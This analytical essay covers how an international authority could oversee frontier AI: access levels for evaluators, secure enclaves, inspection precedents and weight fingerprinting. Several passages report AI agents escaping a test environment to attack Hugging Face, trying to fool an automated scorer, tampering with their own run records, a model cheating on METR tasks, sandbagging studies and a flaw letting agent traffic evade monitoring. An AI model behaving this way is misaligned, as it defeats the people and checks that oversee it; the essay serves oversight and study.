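# Technology access and financing for an international authority over frontier AI

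## What the authority would oversee and what it would lack

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, asked UN member states to explore an international institution for the most capable AI models. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the appeal alongside the General Assembly in New York. Such an authority would set standards for these models, check that companies meet them, and call governments together when a model is found to have dangerous abilities. Governments have not begun to negotiate one.

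*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, has 22 signatories. The countries that signed include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc counts 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), probably because Finland signed twice, through its president and its prime minister. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), as were Japan and India (Stanciuc, 2026). Most of the companies that the authority would oversee are in the United States and China.

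The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds.

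This is weaker than some press coverage suggested. The signatories agreed to explore an institution, not to create one. "Enable verification" could mean an inspectorate or a common method that national bodies apply at home. "Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, since only a government can impose the duty, and the two governments with the most developers under their law did not sign. The Hindustan Times pointed out that the signatories founded no agency and named no thresholds. Two other gaps matter more for what follows. The text contains nothing about funding, whether through a budget, contributions or fees. It also contains nothing about who would grant evaluators access, under what law, or what would happen if a company refused.

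Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a global agreement is a detour. In cash.ch's report *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that such an agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on, and that the European Union and the United States could bind them now by enforcing existing law on AI and computer intrusion. He is right about the timing, but his remedy needs the same two governments to act, and it does nothing for a country that has neither a large market nor an AI developer of its own.

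### The absent governments and the UN calendar

The United States objects on principle to international control of AI. Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by the Global Times. A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against letting dialogue on AI drift toward global governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States has opposed even the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which only summarises existing research and does no inspections. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States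 and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the UN's record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

Britain and France seem to object less to the idea than to the venue. The British prime minister would rather work out safety standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, and ChannelNews, in *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), guessed that some of the absentees wanted to lead a text of their own. France soon did so when Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September appeal among the efforts it builds on. Six governments and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, but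 the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, as BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The developers committed to making evaluation by qualified independent experts possible, and the signatories will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The Paris Call goes further than the September appeal in one respect, because companies that hold models signed it, but BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce it.

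The September text remains open for endorsement. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, two commentators who want middle-sized powers to take the lead, say more than 30 leaders have endorsed it, according to PYMNTS's 30 October summary, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Their figure is not an official tally.

The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026 to build support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, gives both dates. The Dialogue is a UN forum where governments, companies and researchers discuss AI rules. Representatives from 170 countries attended the first one in Geneva in July 2026, and the second will be in New York (Donmez 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The December plenary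 is a debate and will not create a new body. The closest thing to a negotiating proposal is the UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, which Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested five days after the September launch. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the Assembly to open talks, according to Biometric Update.

Demand for wider access to AI will also shape any body the Assembly creates. In November its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, adopted a Russian resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The sponsors warn against a few companies and states monopolizing AI and want wider access for developing countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). They also back the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, as RAPSI noted in *Комитет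 Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). Many of the states whose votes an authority would need put getting the technology ahead of overseeing it.

### Models, weights, compute and evaluations

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A list of frontier models goes out of date within months, so an authority would need a rule for deciding which models it oversees.

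A developer trains such a model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Further training shapes how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish their weights. Others keep them on servers they control and sell access over the internet, which lets them monitor users and cut them off. Once weights leave a developer's control, nobody can recall them, as Biometric Update observes. The authority must therefore choose between holding a copy, which creates another place from which the model can leak, and working on the developer's machines and on the developer's terms.

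Compute means the chips and computing time used to train, run or test a model. Training uses a very large number of chips together for one long period. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips per user, but the number needed grows with use, and an evaluator who wants thousands of test runs needs a lot of compute.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections hold. To measure capability, an evaluator might have the model try many times to break into a practice network, and record how often it succeeds and how far it gets. The model's protections (refusal training, filters and monitors) can hide a capability, because a model that declines the task scores zero on a skill it may well have. To measure the protections, the evaluator leaves them on and tries to get past them. The two tests call for different versions of the same model,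 so a developer can grant the access needed for one and withhold the access needed for the other.

A few private companies hold the frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, most of the others are Chinese, and the exceptions include Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, points out that no multilateral body has technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work, while Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test models under voluntary agreements. Expertise is less concentrated than hardware. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a proposal for other countries to build models jointly, says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or now work in countries outside the United States and China. It also says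 that those countries would have to pool their computing power to train a frontier model, and would probably need to invest much more to keep up.

The companies are bound by the law of their home governments. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. A similar order would apply to nearly everyone on an international body's staff, because they would be foreign nationals.

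The authority would have to oversee models that a developer is still training or using in-house, because a remit that started at release would have missed the incidents that alarmed the signatories. The signatories ask for testing before deployment, but these incidents happened even earlier. In July, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) got out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its systems had reached third parties after a configuration error gave them internet access. Biometric Update stresses that all this happened during testing, before the systems reached customers.

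### Four tasks and what each one needs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, described four institutional models three years before the September launch. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on risks and opportunities, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international standards, help states apply them, and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together for joint safety work. The UN's Scientific Panel is now a rough counterpart of the first model. The September signatories have in mind something closest to the second, and most of the difficulty lies in monitoring compliance, which the paper includes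 only as a possible function.

It helps to divide the work by task, because the tasks differ so much in what they need.

Setting standards means specifying which tests a developer must run, what counts as a serious incident, and what the thresholds are. Existing bodies already do similar work. According to Biometric Update, a study group of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, increased its work items on AI agents from eight to 25 in a year. Drafting standards of this kind doesn't require access to any developer's model weights, but people who draft them without their own test results depend on what developers tell them.

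Evaluating a model means testing it, or repeating the developer's tests to see whether the results hold. This requires access to the model, compute to run it, a secure place to work, and people who know how to draw out abilities that the model does not show on the first attempt.

Verifying limits on training is a different job again. Suppose that states agree that nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of compute unless certain conditions are in place. The compute that goes into a training run is roughly

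*number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training.*

A training run on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 per cent of full speed, performs about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Half as many chips running for 200 days give the same total, as does a run split between two sites. An inspector therefore has to know how many chips there are, where they are, what they were doing and for how long. An inspector can read a finished model's size from its weights, but not the length of its training, so the inspector needs a right to enter data centres and examine both the sites and their records.

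Holding a meeting of states would be the authority's cheapest task. France brought the Security Council together on frontier AI on 23 September by using its turn as president. Knowing when to call a meeting would be expensive. OpenAI rates its own models against "High" and "Critical" thresholds for cyber capability, and unless someone else can check such ratings, a company's own judgement determines when governments meet.

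| Task | Model access | Compute | Legal right of entry | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | None to begin with; other bodies' test results help | Office computing | None | A small secretariat and borrowed experts | Salaries and meetings |
| Evaluating models | Deep, repeated, and before release | Enough for thousands of test runs, owned or lent | Dispensable while developers cooperate | Test engineers; specialists in cyber, biology and chemistry | Competitive pay, computing time, secure premises |
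| Verifying limits on training | Training records, and sometimes the weights | Some, to analyse records and rerun samples | Indispensable, for data centres as well as offices | Inspectors; chip and data-centre engineers | Large and steady, whatever the political weather |
| Convening states | None directly, but a trusted report that a model has crossed a threshold | Office computing | None, though someone must have a duty to report | Diplomats and a few analysts | Small |

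A standards secretariat can therefore start with little and improve over time. A verification agency needs more from the start, and access matters more than money, because its findings are useful only if it can inspect anywhere a large training run might take place. If the September signatories were its only members, it would have the right to inspect hardly any of the world's frontier training, and a clean report would reassure nobody. Balakrishnan seems to have recognized this difference, since he pointed to the International Telecommunication Union for standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification.

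Accascina would start in the second row of the table. He proposes a small standing evaluation unit built from existing UN resources, such as the International Computing Centre, and would invite the laboratories to extend to it the agreements they honour in London and Washington. The companies would gain a credential recognised beyond those two countries, which may persuade some of them to join. But each developer would decide how much access to give, and the nuclear precedent he cites is less encouraging than he suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's inspections, did not open for signature until 1968.

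## What access to a model the work requires

Developers that invite outside testers decide how much access to give them. One tester gets roughly a customer's account, while another gets a version of the model that no longer refuses requests, its private reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about the company. These differences matter most when a test finds no dangerous capability. If a tester gets a model to break into a practice network, that proves the model can do it, whatever the terms of access. A failed attempt proves much less, because the model may have refused, run out of attempts, or deliberately underperformed. Governments will mostly want assurance that a model stays below some capability threshold, which is the kind of finding that requires the most access.

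Researchers describe access in terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view, including the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest recent scheme. It grades model access, information about the model and working time separately, then combines the three into levels. AL1 combines black-box access with basic information, AL2 grey-box access with more detail, and AL3 white-box access with nearly all information.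 Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today. They wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Papers define "grey-box" and "white-box" access differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access or something close to it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not to the model's internals. A treaty should list the specific items to be provided, because parties would disagree about what "grey-box access" includes.

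### Queries, with and without the protections

An evaluator with black-box access can query the model through a programming interface and read its answers, as a customer can. This is enough to find out how the product behaves and whether its protections stop a given request. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because such tests show how the system would behave in practice, which is true of the product as sold.

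Testing a model with its protections and usage limits in place reveals little about the underlying model, because the protections interfere with the tests and the limits cap the number of attempts. The cap seriously weakens the tests. If a model succeeds at a hard task in 2 per cent of attempts, an evaluator who tries 20 times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no success. That chance falls below 2 per cent with 200 attempts, which a patient attacker will make.

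Access through an ordinary interface exposes little that the developer does not already sell. It can still leak training data and let a rival train an imitation of the model on its answers, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

The next step up is the same interface without safeguards. The developer either disables the filters that screen prompts and answers or supplies a "helpful-only" variant that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Capability tests need one or the other. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access and include it in AL1. Such access doesn't show whether the model is performing at its full ability. It also gives the evaluator a tool that would help with a real attack, and anyone who stole the evaluator's credentials would have that tool too.

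Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to search, so evaluators try what occurs to them and miss rare failures, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). They cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. At the time, as far as was publicly known, voluntary audits of the leading closed models had gone little further than queries. Developers have since begun to give evaluators versions without protections, which resolves the problem with filters but not the other two.

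### The model's reasoning and the record of each run

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers usually withhold the full text from customers. An evaluator who can read it can often tell whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it, is declining to do it, or is doing badly on purpose. This works only if the model states its intentions in that text.

METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, had this text and a version of the model without protections when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the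 same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding the cheating runs gives 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. If a treaty set a threshold at 100 hours, the same runs could put the model well under or far over it, depending on how cheating was scored. An authority that received only the score would not know that someone had chosen between scoring rules. With the record of each run, including the commands, the results and the reasoning, a second evaluator can score the runs again.

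METR could not settle everything from the records. It judged that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art, but based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the general trend. It also warned that testing before release cannot show whether a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring. Finding that out requires deep access to internal systems.

Here the developer exposes how its model works through a problem, which OpenAI guards closely. OpenAI limited METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning.

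### Fine-tuning and the inside of the model

A model can defeat all of this by sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, if nobody detects it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how far deeper access helps. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on chosen tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, not told which two, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and examine the models' internals. It classified one of the five models correctly. It then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models (train them further on its own examples), and classified two of the five correctly.

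Fine-tuning was worse than guessing at identifying which models were sandbagging, but it worked rather well for measuring what they could do. Training on one correct demonstration was enough to bring both sandbagging models back to full performance. Some honest models improved too, so improvement after fine-tuning is poor evidence of sandbagging. An authority that wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score without settling the question of intent. Taylor and colleagues caution that their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

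Fine-tuning can run entirely on the developer's servers. The risk is that the evaluator learns which set of training examples removes a model's protections, which would help an attacker if it leaked.

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can read the probability of each possible next word, the activations (the intermediate numbers that each layer computes) and finally the weights. Goyal and colleagues measured how much activations help in detecting lies. They trained small detectors (probes) to distinguish lies from honest replies in four openly available language models, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the activations of a single layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Further layers added almost nothing on average, so a developer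 could provide most of the benefit by sharing the activations of one layer.

However, the best-equipped probes' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. An alarm from a probe is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but the lack of one is a poor reason to clear it.

Another experiment by Goyal and colleagues favours deep access more clearly. It simulated a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The probes did no better than chance when they used only the answers, however much data and computing power they had, but they improved when they had access to the internals. The experiment used tiny classifiers with five input values each, so the size of the gain means little for a frontier model. The reasoning still applies, because an evaluator who sees only answers has to trust whoever passes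 them on.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a study of hidden triggers and secret loyalties in AI models, concludes that black-box tests are insufficient for national security and recommends white-box tests together with audits of the training data. Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier exercise in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

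The authority does not need to hold a copy of the weights for any of this. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy it. In their comparison, this arrangement supports every attack, interpretability method and kind of fine-tuning they list. A skilled evaluator with enough readings of the internals could still work out the model's architecture and possibly reconstruct some of its weights, according to Charnock and colleagues.

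### Records, internal systems and staff

Training records can be used to check limits on compute, and they also show what data a model learned from. Even full access to the model cannshow whether anyone monitors the AI agents working inside the company. To find that out, an evaluator needs to see internal test results and logs and to question people at the company.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it privately how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a group of agents running without human knowledge. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams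 and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR tester at Anthropic found that changing one setting made the company's monitoring system mislabel its agents' traffic, so that much of it would probably have escaped monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

METR's August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the fullest test of what investigators can learn from records. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. They also questioned nine researchers. They established that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.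 They also found that the agents, which were taking a hacking test, wanted to learn how its automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. The investigators could hardly have learned these motives from Hugging Face's own logs.

OpenAI chose which records METR saw, and its choices affected METR's report. For the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found through a simple search for runs that had used the message board. METR says the broader data greatly strengthened its report.

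METR's investigation had serious limits, which it discloses. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigators could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not search it. There was too much material for them to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also tampered with their own records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, METR found commands that differed from the ones the agent had run, though all of these appeared to be small tests of the technique.

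Goyal and colleagues present the terms of this investigation as a sign of how little authority outside auditors have, and the terms do support that reading. The evidence was still enough for a detailed account of the attack, but everyone had to rely on OpenAI's word about whether the problem was fixed. Most regulators would start with less evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses an outside regulator as its typical example of a black-box investigator, who needs the model owner's cooperation to get deeper access.

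### An example: help with a cyberattack

Suppose that the authority has to judge whether a new model could give serious help with an attack on a company's network. A sensible order would be:

1. Get the developer's own cyber test results, with the methods, and a list of the tools the model will have. This exposes little and shows the evaluator where the gaps are.
2. Test the version without protections on practice networks, hundreds of times, with its reasoning and full run records. If the model gets in by legitimate means, the evaluator has the finding and needs no deeper access. If it fails, the evaluator reads the runs to see why, because some failures will be the test's fault. The creators of ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break in the way the task demands, according to METR.
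3. If the model still seems weak, fine-tune it on a few correct demonstrations, test it again, and use the higher score.
4. Look at activations only if the evidence conflicts, for instance if the model fails the tests but staff have seen it do similar work inside the company.
5. Turn the protections back on and try to get past them as a customer would, ideally with sight of the filters' verdicts. This shows what an outsider could get from the product today.
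6. Find out who inside the company can use the unprotected version and what its agents can reach. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters on purpose for the July tests, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Testing for dangerous capabilities comes before testing protections because the results determine how much the protections matter. If the model still fails at dangerous tasks after fine-tuning, an unreliable filter is a smaller worry. If it succeeds, public safety depends on the filters and the company's internal controls, so testing those deserves most of the remaining time.

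### The minimum for each finding, and the case for less

| Finding | Minimum access | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The product blocks a dangerous request | Ordinary queries | What the model could do without protections |
| The model can do a dangerous task | Version without protections, with run records | How much more it could do |
| The model probably cannot do the task | The same, with raw reasoning and fine-tuning | Skills that neither method draws out |
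| The model shows no sign of a backdoor or hidden loyalty | Activations and weights on the developer's machines, with training data | A good deal, since no method is reliable |
| The company controls its own use of the model | Internal systems, logs and staff interviews | Whatever the company did not disclose |
| The cause of an incident | Run records that the investigator selects, staff, and the model involved | Missing or falsified records |

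Developers would prefer to give only the kinds of access near the top of this table. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated, and later evidence on hidden behaviour goes against it.

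The worry about trade secrets is partly justified, because an evaluator who works with several developers may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Contracts can require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a rival, whereas a developer's own employees may be free to join one at once, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. The conditions that developers set in return for access are a greater danger to an authority. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR acknowledges that OpenAI could lawfully have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions. An authority could let developers redact technical details, but it should not let them veto findings.

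Security is the developers' strongest argument for limiting access. An unprotected model, or a list of ways around its filters, can do harm in the wrong hands. This risk is mainly a reason to control where and how evaluators work, with secure rooms and company-managed devices. It is a weaker reason to show them less, because even remote access to a limited interface leaves credentials that someone could steal.

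Testing can also delay a launch. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as adequate for most evaluations, and the developer may change the model while the testers work. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, who say that evaluators with so little time often find only the obvious problems. Evaluators could start earlier, on unfinished versions, and embedding evaluators with continuing access would let them do much of the work without delaying a launch. That would take more of the developer's staff time, spread over the year.

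Goyal and colleagues suggest that a developer that refuses access to a model's internals could offer more queries and computing power instead. This works when the finding is an average over many answers, such as whether a classifier treats two groups alike. In that case, they found that data and computing power mattered more than access. It works badly for backdoors, which Charnock and colleagues expect to remain very hard to find through queries even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. For most findings about capability, an authority could reasonably give up activations in exchange for more test runs. It should not trade away the unprotected version of the model or the run records, because without them the extra runs would mostly measure the filters.

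## Where inspection takes place and who guards the weights

To test a model, someone has to bring it and the test questions together. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer, the developer can read them, and its next model may learn the answers in training. If the developer sends its weights to the evaluator, it risks losing its most valuable asset. Until August 2026, one side always had to take such a risk, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on private data. The authority could inspect models in any of four places.

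| Place | What moves | Who could cheat | Who could steal | If the developer withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers, from a distance | Questions go in and answers come out | The developer, by switching models or reading the questions | A thief with the evaluator's login could use the model but not copy it | Testing stops at once |
| The developer's premises | Inspectors, and the notes they take away | The developer, by choosing what they see | An inspector, or whoever recruits one | Inspectors keep their notes but cannot repeat a test |
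| A sealed computing environment | Encrypted weights and encrypted questions | The host and the chipmaker together, or the writer of code that nobody else has read | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection | No new sessions, though earlier results survive |
| The authority's own laboratory | A copy of the weights | The developer, by sending a different version; the authority, by using the model for other purposes | Hackers, staff and member governments | Testing of that version can go on, but no newer one arrives |

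### Testing from a distance and on the premises

Remote testing is the cheapest arrangement and does not require moving the weights. A contract can forbid the developer to record the questions, but they can still leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites strong evidence that test material had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. A model that has practised a hacking task looks more capable than it is, which does not help the developer. Leaks help the developer only when they make a model look safer than it is, as happens when the model has learned to refuse the exact requests on a list.

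Remote access is also the easiest to cut off, and someone other than the developer may make that decision. The US government blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) early access to models and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

Inspectors on the premises can pick a machine, watch staff load a model onto it, read logs and question engineers. They still depend on the company's software to find out what the machine is running. Searching them at the door would do little to protect the weights, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The company has to keep inspectors away from any machine that could copy the weights.

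### What chemical inspectors may see

Chemical companies also have secrets that a visiting inspector could steal. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects plants in 193 member states. Its strongest power is the challenge inspection. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that one member can demand an inspection of another at 12 hours' notice, and that the suspected state cannot refuse.

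The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspection tolerable through managed access. Under its Verification Annex, the inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit who enters a room. It may also restrict sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. The same rule could apply to a data centre, because an inspector doesn't need to read the training code to find out how many chips were running and for how long.

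Inspectors seal any samples they take away, and at least two designated laboratories analyse them. The inspected state may keep a portion of each sample. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave, and a commission hears disputes over breaches. The closest equivalent for AI would be an encrypted copy of the tested weights and run records, kept in the developer's building. Opening it would require two keys, one held by the developer and one by the authority. METR could have used such a copy in August, because OpenAI had already deactivated the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. A neutral party would have to hold a spare of the developer's key so that the developer could not block access to the copy.

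The precedent has weaknesses. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The rules allow up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. Chemical residues may survive that long, but a company can delete a model in minutes, so an AI authority would need to require companies to preserve records at all times. The US Senate consented to the convention in 1997 on condition that no sample taken in the United States go to a foreign laboratory, and it would probably be no more permissive about model weights.

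### Sealed environments and the two pilots

A secure enclave is a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its memory with a key that even the machine's owner cannot read. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short number that anyone can compute from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. In the design that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, a session runs as follows:

1. One party rents the machine and starts it. It can switch the machine off, but has no other special power.
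2. The chip signs hashes of the software on the machine. Each party checks them against the software it expects.
3. The developer sends in its weights and the evaluator its questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the code that the other wants to run. Either may black out parts of its own code, if the software confirms that those parts cannot send data out. Nothing runs until both approve.
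5. The machine runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

To spy on a session, the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to collude, or someone would have to find a flaw in the secure hardware. Researchers have found such flaws in earlier generations.

The first pilot, in 2024, used a stand-in model and dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the British institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes, even though everyone was on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent most of the remaining time agreeing on what to run.

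In August 2026 Google became the first company to put a proprietary model through the process. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested the model on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, using prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure and not about the model.

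It was also less neutral than the term "double-blind" implies, because Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that verified the chip's signature. AVERI knew and accepted that some of the model's code was proprietary and that nobody outside Google could inspect it. An authority should insist on a host with no stake in the model and a verification service that the developer does not run.

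The pilot was also small, running Flash-Lite on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many machines, and the timing of the traffic between them could reveal how the model works. The pilot left out the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities, in which agents use tools for hours or evaluators fine-tune the model. Because both sides approve all code, a developer can veto any test unless a treaty lists in advance the analyses it must accept. For now, enclaves suit fixed sets of secret questions, including ones on biological weapons that a government would not show to a company.

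### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one. An inspector can check for this with a hash, which works as a fingerprint of the weights. The inspector computes the hash on the machine that runs the test, keeps the result, and computes it again months later on a machine that serves customers. If the two hashes match, the files are the same, since nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the authority could publish it.

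The inspector has to compute the fingerprint, or get it from hardware that signs it, because a developer reporting its own fingerprint can repeat the old one after changing the model. Commercial services already do something similar. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that approves specific versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions, and publishes those approvals in a form outsiders can verify.

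An inspector can check a random sample of servers instead of every one. If a developer runs a different model on 1 per cent of its servers, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that the inspector has a complete list of servers and that the developer cannot predict which ones the inspector will pick.

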